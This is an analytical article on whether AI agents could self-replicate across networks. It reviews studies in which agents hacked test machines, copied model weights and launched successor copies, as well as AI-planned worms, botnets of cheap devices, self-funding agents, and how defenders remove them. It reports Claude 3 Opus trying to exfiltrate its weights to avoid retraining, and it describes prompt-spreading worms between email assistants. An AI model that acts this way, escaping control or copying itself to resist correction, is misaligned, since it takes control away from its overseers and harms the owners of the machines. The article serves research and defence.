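The Palisade study tested the whole sequence. In each run, an agent ran on one machine, and another machine hosted a web application built for the test with a security flaw. A single prompt named the target and told the agent to break in, find login details and set up the model and the agent program on that machine. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the copied model answered requests. They did more than 1,000 runs across all their experiments.

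The table shows results for the first target. The last two columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Refusals | Full control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 77 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 1 of 26 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 0 of 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 of 59 | 58% | 33% |
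| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 97% | 81% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 runs and produced a working copy in 33% of the other 36.

The Claude rows show why success at one stage can mislead. A test that scored only hacking would have given Opus 4 a perfect result and shown no progress over the next two versions. But Opus 4 produced a working copy in only two of 36 runs. It usually failed to transfer the weights, and when it did transfer them, it often failed to get the model running. Nearly all the improvement up to Opus 4.6 was in the steps after the break-in.

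Leaving out refusals makes sense if the concern is a person who releases agents on purpose, since that person can train an open-weight model not to refuse. For an unmodified model, the rate over all runs is more relevant. For Qwen3.5-122B, that rate is 7%, compared with 19% when refusals are left out.

The task was also much easier than a real attack. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and it stored login details where an attacker who exploited the flaw could read them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely store login details this way. Each target also had enough disk space for the model's weights (about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B) and suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models.

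### Why the second generation matters more than the first

Researchers prepare the founding agent's machine, install its software and check that it works. The founder's copies have to run on whatever the founder set up. If those copies run but can't make copies of their own, they don't count as units, and the population grows only while the founder keeps making them. Growth over many generations therefore depends on how well the copies reproduce.

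The Claude and GPT agents couldn't transfer their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at installing Qwen. An Opus 4.6 agent could start a population quickly, but its offspring would continue at Qwen's rate, which was 19% on the same target.

Air and colleagues tested later generations by saving the machine that an agent had set up and using it to attack a new target. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 19% of first-generation runs (9 of 47), 9% of second-generation runs (10 of 114) and 6% of third-generation runs (6 of 94).

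With each generation, the agents broke into their targets more often but made working copies of themselves less often. They took full control of the target in 64% of runs in the first generation, 94% in the second and 96% in the third. The share of those break-ins that led to a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. Perhaps the machines that agents had set up were messier places to copy from. But each generation also faced different targets, so we can't tell which of the two explains the drop.

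Even a 9% success rate might be enough for growth if nothing else limited it. If each success adds one unit, growth requires that fewer than 9% of units stop per round, so a unit would have to last for more than 11 attempts on average. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts took as long, a unit would need to last roughly 6 to 11 hours. This rough calculation does not come from the study, and it assumes an endless supply of targets as easy as Palisade's.

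In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the next generation. Air and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent had to launch its successor itself. The agent produced a working copy in two of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and one of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

Their most striking demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Every machine had an entry pointing to the next target, so no agent had to look for one. This single successful chain shows that the process can continue for three generations, but not how often it would succeed.

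### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to plan an attack on each machine. Repairing a fixed set of flaws would stop a conventional worm, but not this one. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, let a whole population of these worms develop. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU.

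Researchers released one agent into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. On average, the agents identified security flaws on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started copies of themselves on 20.4 (62% of the network). The runs reached about five generations of copies on average, and seven at most.

Individual attempts were less successful. Agents identified the flaw in 82% of attempts, took control in 44%, and started a copy on 88% of the machines they controlled. Guan and colleagues describe the 44% as a share of all attempts. But their results for individual machines add up to 337 successful break-ins in 996 attempts, or 34%, which fits better if the 44% covers only attempts that had identified the flaw. An attempt then succeeds from start to finish about 32% of the time:

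0.82 × 0.44 × 0.88 ≈ 0.32

Averaging over machines instead of attempts raises the detection rate to about 80% to 83% and the exploitation rate to 52% to 55%, depending on the type of flaw. Multiplying 80%, 53% and 88% gives about 37%. The two methods differ because agents broke into easy machines quickly and moved on, but attacked the hardest ones repeatedly. All 15 attempts on the easiest machine succeeded, compared with one of 54 on the hardest. The 32% is the better estimate of how often an attempt adds a copy, and the 37% describes a typical machine in this network. The 88% overstates the worm's success rate because it covers only machines the agents had already broken into.

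A worm that succeeds in a third of its attempts can still reach most of a network, because it can try again. The agents made about 66 attempts per run, or roughly two per machine. A failed attempt only took up time in this network, but on a real one it might also alert somebody.

The agents also had a lot of help with copying. Without it, they kept making errors when they installed the software they needed, so Guan and colleagues wrote special tools to package the program, install it and start the copy. The 88% success rate was measured with those tools. The model still had to deal with problems the tools couldn't handle, but the result is little evidence of whether an agent could create such tools by itself.

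Most copies did not have to supply their own model either. In the main runs, every copy used a shared pool of GPUs outside the network, sending its requests back through earlier copies to the machine where the worm started. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to keep going after the loss of any machine, but shutting down that first machine would presumably have stopped every copy in these runs.

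A separate test of copying the model covered 32 attempts in which the agent already had full control of a machine with a GPU. The agent started both the model and a new agent in 68.8% of them, compared with 93.8% for the agent program alone. Using 68.8% instead of 88% in the multiplication, about 25% of attempts would produce a unit with its own model. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different experiments, and it applies only to machines with a suitable GPU, of which the network had five.

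The shared pool may also explain why the number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line at first. If every new copy had added as many attempts as the last, growth should have sped up, but the pool could handle only about ten requests at once per run, however many agents there were. Growth later slowed as the easy targets ran out. The experiment is good evidence that copies can make copies, but not that a population would grow exponentially.

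Guan and colleagues left one run out of their results. They had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and the agents found and shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the agents but missed one, and it spread through the network again. Agents with those passwords didn't need a critical population. A threshold of the kind that Crawley and Tanaka describe can only exist if a lone agent usually fails, and a good enough shortcut, such as these passwords, can make that no longer true.

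### How much carries over to real networks

In both hacking studies, the researchers planted the weaknesses that the agents found. In Guan and colleagues' network, every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and there was no antivirus or active firewall software. Guan and colleagues modelled the weaknesses on real ones, including some that criminals have used, so the individual break-ins are fairly realistic, but the proportion of vulnerable machines is not. If only one machine in 20 had a weakness the agents could use, and the agents spent just as long on the others, their success rate would drop from 32% to 1.6% per attempt. Agents might learn to skip well-protected machines quickly, but the studies didn't test this.

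Agents that carry their own model have even fewer machines to choose from, because they need one with both a weakness they can exploit and a powerful GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the lab. They did not test whether agents could find one, since their agents started with the name of a target that met every requirement.

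The worm took about five days to reach half of a small network with no defenders, because it made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. Guan and colleagues note that this slow pace gives defenders more time than a conventional worm does, but they expect the advantage to shrink as models become faster.

The results may also understate what agents can do. Neither group trained its models for the task. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and used a small model that was already old by the field's standards. Air and colleagues saw the success rate rise from 6% to 81% across three Claude models released within nine months, and the newest models they tested date from early 2026. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to take control of machines through flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. It had access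 to published information about those flaws, so an agent isn't limited to the flaws it learned about in training.

The two studies show that an agent can complete the whole sequence and that its copies can repeat it, which METR's 2023 agents were far from being able to do. But neither 19% nor 32% is an estimate of q, the chance that a lone agent succeeds in a round, for the open internet. To estimate that, researchers would have to test agents on machines they hadn't made vulnerable themselves, and q could easily be tens of times lower there.

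### Stolen weights, accounts and recruits

The evidence is thinner for agents that rely on closed models, which are usually the most capable. None of these experiments had a closed model copy its own weights. Air and colleagues cite a study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate without those documents was 0.5%. The scenario was fictional, and it tested whether the model would try, not whether it could get past a company's security.

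Connecting a new agent to a hosted model looks much easier, because only the agent program has to be copied. One of METR's tasks was to write an agent that used OpenAI's service, and RepliBench tested some steps in buying computing power. Neither tested whether an agent could get an account, start a second agent on it and have that agent do the same. Guan and colleagues did not let their worm use stolen account keys, because they wanted to show it could spread without relying on any AI company. They expect that future worms could use both keys and cloud accounts.

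Researchers have tested recruitment a little more, though in a different form. Guan and colleagues describe earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, who wrote a message that made AI email assistants forward it to other assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) claims to go further, with a message that spreads between different agent systems already in use and needs no human action once it has started. Such messages tend to lose their meaning when agents summarise or paraphrase them, and the paper describes an automated way to make them more durable. It also offers a mathematical proof that agents could block this kind of spread by tracking which text came from outside and limiting what they do after reading it.

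A recruited agent that only forwards a message helps recruit others but may contribute nothing else. One that also joins in the hacking, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, could be as useful as a new copy. Recruitment also avoids the step where most of the Palisade runs failed, because a recruited agent already has a working model and someone else pays to run it.

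## What the copies would run on and who would pay

Unless a new unit is a recruited agent, it needs a source of computing power for as long as it operates. This need is the main difference between a population of AI agents and an ordinary botnet.

In 2016, criminals built a botnet called Mirai from routers, internet-connected cameras and other household devices. They used it to flood servers with traffic, which knocked Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. Each device only has to send data in such an attack, and a cheap camera can do that. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that people had wrongly thought such devices were useless to attackers.

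A copy that runs its own model has to hold the weights in memory and read them for every word it produces. Very few household devices can do that with a model good enough to break into other machines.

### Memory and speed

The size of a model is its number of parameters, which are the numbers in its weights. To get the memory in bytes, multiply the parameters by the bits that each one takes up and divide by eight. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the numbers to 4 bits, which loses some accuracy but needs only a quarter of the memory. For a model with 9 billion parameters:

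9 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 18 GB

9 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 GB

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 2 GB |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 18 GB |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | 52 GB |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 60 GB |

These figures are minimums, because the machine also needs memory for its operating system and for the text the model is working on, and real files tend to be bigger than calculated. A 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fits on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. A TV box with 4 GB can't hold even the 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

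Models that do fit on such devices are not very capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 1-billion-parameter model, a 768 MB file, on a small household computer with 4 GB of memory. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's informal test, but a model that makes such errors would probably struggle to operate an unfamiliar computer.

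Speed is a separate limit. Models produce text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and every token requires another pass through the weights. An agent needs many tokens for each action, because it has to read the last result, decide what to do and write the next command. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested made hundreds of requests to its model for each target, which can take days on slow hardware.

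### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether agents could spread without any data-centre hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested separately whether cheap devices can run a fairly large model, whether a small model can set up inference on unfamiliar hardware, and whether an agent can spread through a network.

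For the hardware experiment, researchers linked fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes. Each cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The model was Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for any one token. This reduces processing but not memory use, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them have to be in memory.

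No single box could hold the model, so the researchers split up its layers, which process each token in sequence. Each box held two layers and passed its result to the next box, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a short paragraph of 200 tokens would take about eight and a half minutes.

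That speed might not drop much if the boxes were in fifteen different homes, because the boxes' own processing would still take up most of the time. If each handover took an extra twentieth of a second over the internet, a token would take about 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6.

In the set-up experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), the model was Qwen3.5-9B, and it installed a different model, Llama3.1-8B. Mirai, an older botnet, also ran on several kinds of chip, but Bailey points out that people had to do some work for each new kind, at least recompiling the program. An agent might do that work by itself. Bailey considers this the new element, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it "in a compelling way".

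The third experiment tested the whole chain on a sealed network of eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can replicate from end to end in these simplified tests. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the test, so the stronger ones were presumably closed.

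Four out of five is a result from a very small sample, and a standard confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 28% to 99%. The task was also made easier because the researchers left the emulated devices open, without a password, so the agent didn't have to break in. They acknowledge that this makes the result an upper bound on real-world success. According to the Russian report, they left out the break-in on purpose because earlier work had already shown that small models can exploit security flaws.

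The model installed on each new device was not GLM-5.2 either. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* describes one model coordinating the spread of another. In a post that appears in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, likewise objects that the capable model ran on separate servers. None of the small models in the study could complete the chain, so the spread seems to have depended on those servers throughout. In the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 similarly installed the weaker Qwen3.5-122B. The gap in ability between the two models is bigger here, because the installed model apparently could not have continued the spread at all.

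Zhou and Freeman don't claim to have built a complete replicator. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes them as writing that the floor and the ceiling do not yet cross, which presumably means that the smallest model able to do the whole job is still too large for cheap devices to run. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and say small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after".

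La Nouvelle Tribune covered the study in November 2026, before that date. It still called the danger theoretical and mentioned no newer test. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying around the summer of 2027, though he added that Anthropic may know more about current research than he does. Even if a small model passes the test on time, it will have done so on unsecured machines, and it would then have to do the same on devices with defenses, at the speed those devices allow.

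### How many units a botnet could hold

Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, shows how many such devices one attacker can collect. La Nouvelle Tribune puts it at more than two million devices, and Cybernews at more than 1.8 million. If each copy of the model takes fifteen boxes, a botnet of that size could run 120,000 to 133,000 copies, each producing 0.39 tokens per second.

Anthropic made the same calculation and, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, estimates that a fleet of Kimwolf's size could hold about 133,000 copies, with the combined processing power of at most about 40 H100s. Forty H100s would fill five standard servers and, assuming each rents for $3 an hour, cost about $2,900 a day. A criminal with money would have little reason to take over devices in two million homes to save that amount. An agent with no money or legal identity might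 have more reason to, and nobody could shut down the copies by closing one account.

Having many units makes up for their slowness only on tasks that can be done in parallel. Thousands of slow units can search for weak devices at once, but in a fifty-step attack where each step depends on the last, every step has to wait for a model that takes minutes to write a paragraph.

Splitting the model also makes it harder for the population to grow, which the headline numbers don't show. Crawley and Tanaka define a unit as the whole group of fifteen boxes, so one captured box adds only a fifteenth of a unit. If each successful attempt captures one box, κ in their equation for lone agents is 1/15. The population then grows only if fewer than 6.7% of units stop per round, even when every attempt succeeds. At the 32% success rate of Guan and colleagues' worm, the limit is about 2.1%, and the average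 unit would have to last for 47 attempts.

Spreading a unit across fifteen boxes also makes it easier to lose. If owners unplug or clean 1% of boxes a day, about 14% of units will lose at least one box each day. A unit could keep spare boxes with the same layers on them, but then the same botnet would hold fewer units.

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. According to Centrum.cz, getting inference running took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. If a unit spent three to six days on each of fifteen boxes, it would need weeks or months to add another unit. Doubling within days therefore seems to require a shortcut. An agent that has worked out how to set up one box could repeat the recorded steps on identical boxes, or future models might become small enough to fit on a single device. The first shortcut is quite plausible, since botnets already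 consist of huge numbers of similar devices.

If the population doubled every four days and nothing slowed it, a single unit would become 133,000 after about 17 doublings, or ten weeks. That is faster than most of the examples in Crawley and Tanaka's theory, but slow for a worm. The calculation also assumes that the last units find new machines as easily as the first did.

### Better hardware, and less of it

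Growth would be much faster on data-centre GPUs. By Anthropic's figures, one H100 has the processing power of at least 50,000 TV boxes, so a stolen server with eight H100s would match at least 400,000. Zhou and Freeman call such chips a clear, high-value target. But the chips are expensive and far scarcer than TV boxes, and their owners usually have other work for them.

Gaming computers are in between. A graphics card with 8 GB of memory can hold a model with 9 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, and a 24 GB card can hold one with 30 billion. Such cards are common in homes and much faster than a TV box, so they might be a more realistic basis for a population than smart ovens. But their owners are more likely to notice when something else is using them.

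Guan and colleagues' worm has run its model on the GPUs of machines it broke into, but only in a test separate from the main experiments. In the main experiments, every copy relied on the researchers' own GPUs, so the worm wasn't self-sustaining. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark overstated these results in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, when he announced that "self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here" and said the worm runs its model on captured GPUs.

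### What the sceptics dispute

Anthropic's study met with much scepticism. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). In a post that Nolan quotes, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents and that the instructions explicitly told them to spread. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim.

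Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit if people come to see small open-weight models as dangerous. But most of the facts the critics cite, including the missing passwords, come from the study itself. Saxton quotes its statement, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The complaint about exaggeration therefore applies more to the forecast and the framing than to the experiments.

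Open devices like those in Anthropic's test also exist outside it. Centrum.cz reports that researchers at the security company Synthient documented how Kimwolf used TV boxes of this kind, and that some had left the factory with the same opening as the test devices. For those boxes, leaving out the break-in was fairly realistic. But ordinary criminals have already taken these boxes, so an AI worm would have to compete for them with much smaller and faster programs.

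Other experts made a more basic objection. They said models are too big to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*.

The claim about size is the weaker of the two. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second can send a 4.5 GB model in half an hour and a 15 GB one in 100 minutes. Even the 119 GB that the Palisade agents had to copy would take only about 13 hours. These transfers take much longer than sending an ordinary worm, which may be a few hundred kilobytes, but much less time than the days that Anthropic's models needed for set-up. An agent could also download an open-weight model from a public site instead of sending its own copy.

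The claim about computing power holds up much better. A very successful botnet would give its agents the power of 40 chips, but split among devices too small to run a strong model and too slow for quick work. So it's reasonable to doubt that cheap devices alone could support a population that "hijacks the internet". They might support one that grows slowly and is hard to remove completely, which is closer to what Zhou and Freeman describe and, as quoted by Cybernews, call a "digital slime mold".

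Bailey's position seems the most useful. He expects self-replicating models to appear, but doubts that a model split across many devices should count as self-replicating in the way a worm or virus does. He also expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders more than it changes what attacks can do. If he is right, the first AI botnets might have human owners, who use agents to save themselves the work of adapting their programs to new devices.

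### Running on somebody else's account

An agent that uses a hosted model avoids nearly all of these hardware problems. The loop is a small program that a cheap server can run, and the model can be far stronger than any that fits on fifteen TV boxes. But the agent needs an account, and someone has to pay for the model's use.

Agents that use stolen account keys run at the victim's expense. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that could fund themselves, cites a cost of about a dollar an hour for one of the cheaper models under some configurations. At that price, a thousand agents running day and night would cost $24,000 a day. Ten agents on one key would cost its owner $240 a day, which a large company might overlook for a while but a small one probably would not.

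When a key's owner or the provider cancels it, all the units on that key stop at once. Crawley and Tanaka's loss rate is an average, so it doesn't show these sudden losses. Suppose a population of 1,000 units has ten units on each key and each key lasts five days. The population needs 20 new keys a day to keep its size. If the provider learns to recognise the agents by their requests, it could cancel most of the keys in one afternoon, and a population that depends on that provider would collapse however fast it had been growing.

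Anyone who wants to run agents without permission has to choose between a hosted model, which the provider can cut off, and an open-weight model, which is usually weaker and needs hardware that they have to find, steal or pay for.

Whether agents could keep running on stolen access depends mainly on how long that access lasts and how quickly they can replace it. None of the replication experiments measured either. Zhou and Freeman mention the related possibility of a model that "scams people for compute credits", but did not test it.

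### Agents that pay their own way

An agent with money could rent a server without breaking into anything, and the owner would have no reason to object as long as the payments arrived. Renting has the most developed theory of any way for an agent to get computing power, but also the least evidence.

Qu and colleagues define a *self-sovereign agent* as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels leading to it. At the first level, a human sponsor provides the accounts and computing power, as with nearly all agents today. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs but still depends on one host or account that somebody can close. At the third, it learns to set up copies on other servers, and at the fourth, it learns to change its own methods when conditions change.

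To pay its own way, an agent has to meet a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. Its costs over the same period are inference, tools, servers, transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. Revenue from the few jobs that go well has to cover the cost of every attempt, including the failures.

Qu and colleagues add that a population can persist only if its agents start new copies faster than others take them down. Crawley and Tanaka's equation for lone agents has the same condition, but money also limits the rate of copying, because a unit can't add copies faster than it saves up for them.

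Qu and colleagues' best example of actual earnings is an agent that reportedly wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and brought in about $200 of revenue in a week, or about ten cents a post. They don't report its costs. If the agent had run continuously at a dollar an hour, inference alone would have cost $168, leaving $32. At that rate, it would have taken more than five weeks to save enough for one copy's first week of inference. Copies writing similar posts would also compete for the same readers, so each might earn less than the original did.

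Agents do worse on harder work. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed 2.5% to a professional standard. If every attempt cost $10, each successful project would have to pay $400 for the agent to break even. Real clients would also stop hiring an account that failed 39 times out of 40. The figure is from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence of what the best agents could earn now. Qu and colleagues conclude that there is still limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods under realistic conditions, and that researchers lack tests that measure revenue and costs together.

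In June 2025, Anthropic described a more realistic trial, in which Claude managed an automated store in the company's office for about a month. Anthropic provided both the premises and the model, so even a very profitable store would not have shown that an agent can cover its own costs.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) is the most detailed study of servers that pay for their own copies. Dogariu and Pouwelse designed a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos, each with its own Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, fixed rules rather than a language model determine whether a server extends its lease, pays for a new server, or sends its remaining money to another one before its own lease expires. Dogariu and Pouwelse present this as the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire its hardware on a commercial market,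 but they tested it only in simulation, using the real server software with a private Bitcoin network and an imitation of the rental company.

In one run, the founding server started with €10,000 and had no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and all of them had shut down by day 153. At the study's price of €98 per server for 30 days, €10,000 buys about 102 months of server time, and 33 servers that each last about three months use up nearly all of it. The copies earned nothing, so without them the founder could have run for more than eight years on the same money.

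In the other run, the servers had income and the fleet lasted all 510 days. It had 268 births and 190 deaths, and mostly stayed between 40 and 80 live servers. But the researchers' software made all the payments. They set the payouts at ten times the rent, partly because the overloaded test network lost about half of them, so the servers probably received about five times their rent. The researchers say this is well above what such servers could realistically earn.

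Copies can multiply faster when each server earns more above its rent. A server that earns five times its rent can save the €98 for a copy's first month in about a week, while one that earns 10% more than its rent needs ten months. Both meet the break-even condition, but the second would add copies so slowly that even a low loss rate could wipe out the population.

Dogariu and Pouwelse also raised the total payout as the fleet grew, so new servers never took income from old ones. This is the same generous assumption as Crawley and Tanaka's constant κ. Real users have a limited amount to spend, and Dogariu and Pouwelse mention an old finding that 70% of users on the file-sharing network Gnutella shared nothing. They treat who would pay as the main open problem for a real deployment.

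A fleet with a language model on every server would have to earn much more to cover its costs. The €98 pays for storage but not a GPU. Running a model at a dollar an hour would add $720 over the same 30 days, so each server would cost roughly eight times as much.

The first agents to cover their own costs may well do so for a human owner. Qu and colleagues think early developers are likely to choose arrangements that bring them money, such as a wallet shared with all the copies or a tax on each copy's surplus. A shared wallet would also let the developer stop the copies by taking the money out. Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers have an even simpler weakness. They all check the same code repository every minute and install whatever they find there, so whoever controls the repository controls all the servers.

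## What removes agents: detection, takedown and patching

Growth depends as much on how long agents survive as on how often they succeed, but forecasts cover survival much less. Crawley and Tanaka use one constant, the loss rate μ, for everything that can stop a unit. A unit can be lost because an owner cancels a stolen key, somebody restarts a machine, a provider closes an account, police take a server, a rival intruder deletes the agent, or the agent's money runs out. If four of these causes each independently remove 5% of units per round, together they remove about 18.5%.

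A loss rate also means little unless we know how long a round takes. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), an article on the findings of Google's threat researchers, mentions a botnet that used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models. The credentials worked for about 24 hours before being revoked. Suppose every unit lasted that long. With one attempt an hour, about 4% of units would stop per round, so a population that gains one unit per success would need to succeed in more than 4% of its attempts to grow. If faster models cut each attempt to six minutes, that threshold would fall to about 0.4%. Speeding up the agents therefore lowers μ even if defenders remove them as quickly as before.

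Other thieves kept their access for longer, or at least did more damage with it. Help Net Security reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of a dollar an hour for a cheaper model, and at that rate $100,000 a day would pay for more than 4,000 agents. Thieves also resell stolen access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, so an agent that lost its access could buy more if it had some money.

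### Losses that rise with the population, and losses that fall

Holding μ constant is probably wrong for most causes of loss, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. Nobody has measured any of these causes for spreading agents, so the table gives a best guess for each.

| Cause | Share of units lost as the population grows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owners cancel stolen keys | Probably rises | More units per key means a bigger bill |
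| Providers shut off accounts | Rises, in jumps | More examples make the agents easier to recognise, and one new rule can stop many at once |
| Machines restart | About constant | Owners restart them for unrelated reasons |
| Police seize servers | Either | Police prefer large targets but can only run so many operations |
| Rival malware removes agents | Rises | Intruders compete for the same weak machines |
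| Budgets run out | Constant if each unit earns its own money, rises if all share a fixed sum | A fixed sum has to cover more units |

Google recently disabled accounts involved in several campaigns that abused stolen cloud access, disrupting the campaigns, according to SecurityBrief US. Croucher reports in *The Internet Is Hobbes’s Nightmare, Now With AI* that police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains behind three malware operations in November 2026.

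Patches are not in the table because they mostly affect additions. A patch closes the way into a machine, but it doesn't usually remove an intruder already inside.

Growth stops if losses rise enough to match additions. In the earlier example of agents working alone, 100 units add 30 in a round. If losses start at 10% and rise by one percentage point for every 50 units, they reach 30% at 1,000 units, and the population stops growing.

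But the share lost can also fall as the population grows, if defenders can handle only a fixed number of cases. Suppose ordinary losses stay at 10% and defenders remove another 200 units each round, whatever the population. A population of 900 then adds 270 units and loses 290, so it shrinks, while a population of 1,100 adds 330 and loses 310, so it grows. This makes 1,000 a critical population instead of a ceiling, even though these agents don't cooperate. Something similar protects periodical cicadas, which emerge in such numbers that birds can't eat them all.

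Real losses might go through both stages, rising once defenders notice the population and falling again if it overwhelms them. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who studied how to detect AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, worry about the second stage. They expect agents to attack many sectors at once, which could strain the people and systems that sort through security alerts.

### What past outbreaks did

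Ordinary malware provides decades of evidence on how infections grow and how people remove them. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to cause widespread disruption. Within a day it had infected thousands of computers, by the usual estimate roughly 10% of those on the internet. No central server controlled it, so defenders had no server to seize. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it kept running regardless, and copies piled up until machines slowed to a crawl, which made the worm very easy to notice. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but other machines soon infected it again unless somebody had patched the security holes it used.

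Slammer, from January 2003, is the standard example of a fast worm. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. At its starting speed it would have infected that many in less than two and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Network operators brought the outbreak under control within hours by blocking the worm's traffic, though stray copies kept sending it for years.

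Mirai, the 2016 botnet of cameras and routers, was slower. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that it took over about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling every 75 minutes early on, and then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to attack home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

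A simple model from epidemiology, for infections that a victim can catch more than once, reproduces most of this:

dI/dt = KI(1 − I/V) − μI

I is the number of infected machines, and V is the number of vulnerable machines, infected or not. K is how many others each infected machine infects per hour while targets are plentiful, and μ is the share of infections that end per hour. If K is larger than μ, the infection grows exponentially at first, slows as targets run short, and levels off at I = V(1 − μ/K).

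Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it but left the device vulnerable. If every device restarted once a day on average, μ would be 1/24 per hour, or about 0.04. Mirai's early doubling time implies a K of about 0.6 per hour. At those rates, the botnet would still hold 93% of the vulnerable devices, because restarted devices would be reinfected within hours.

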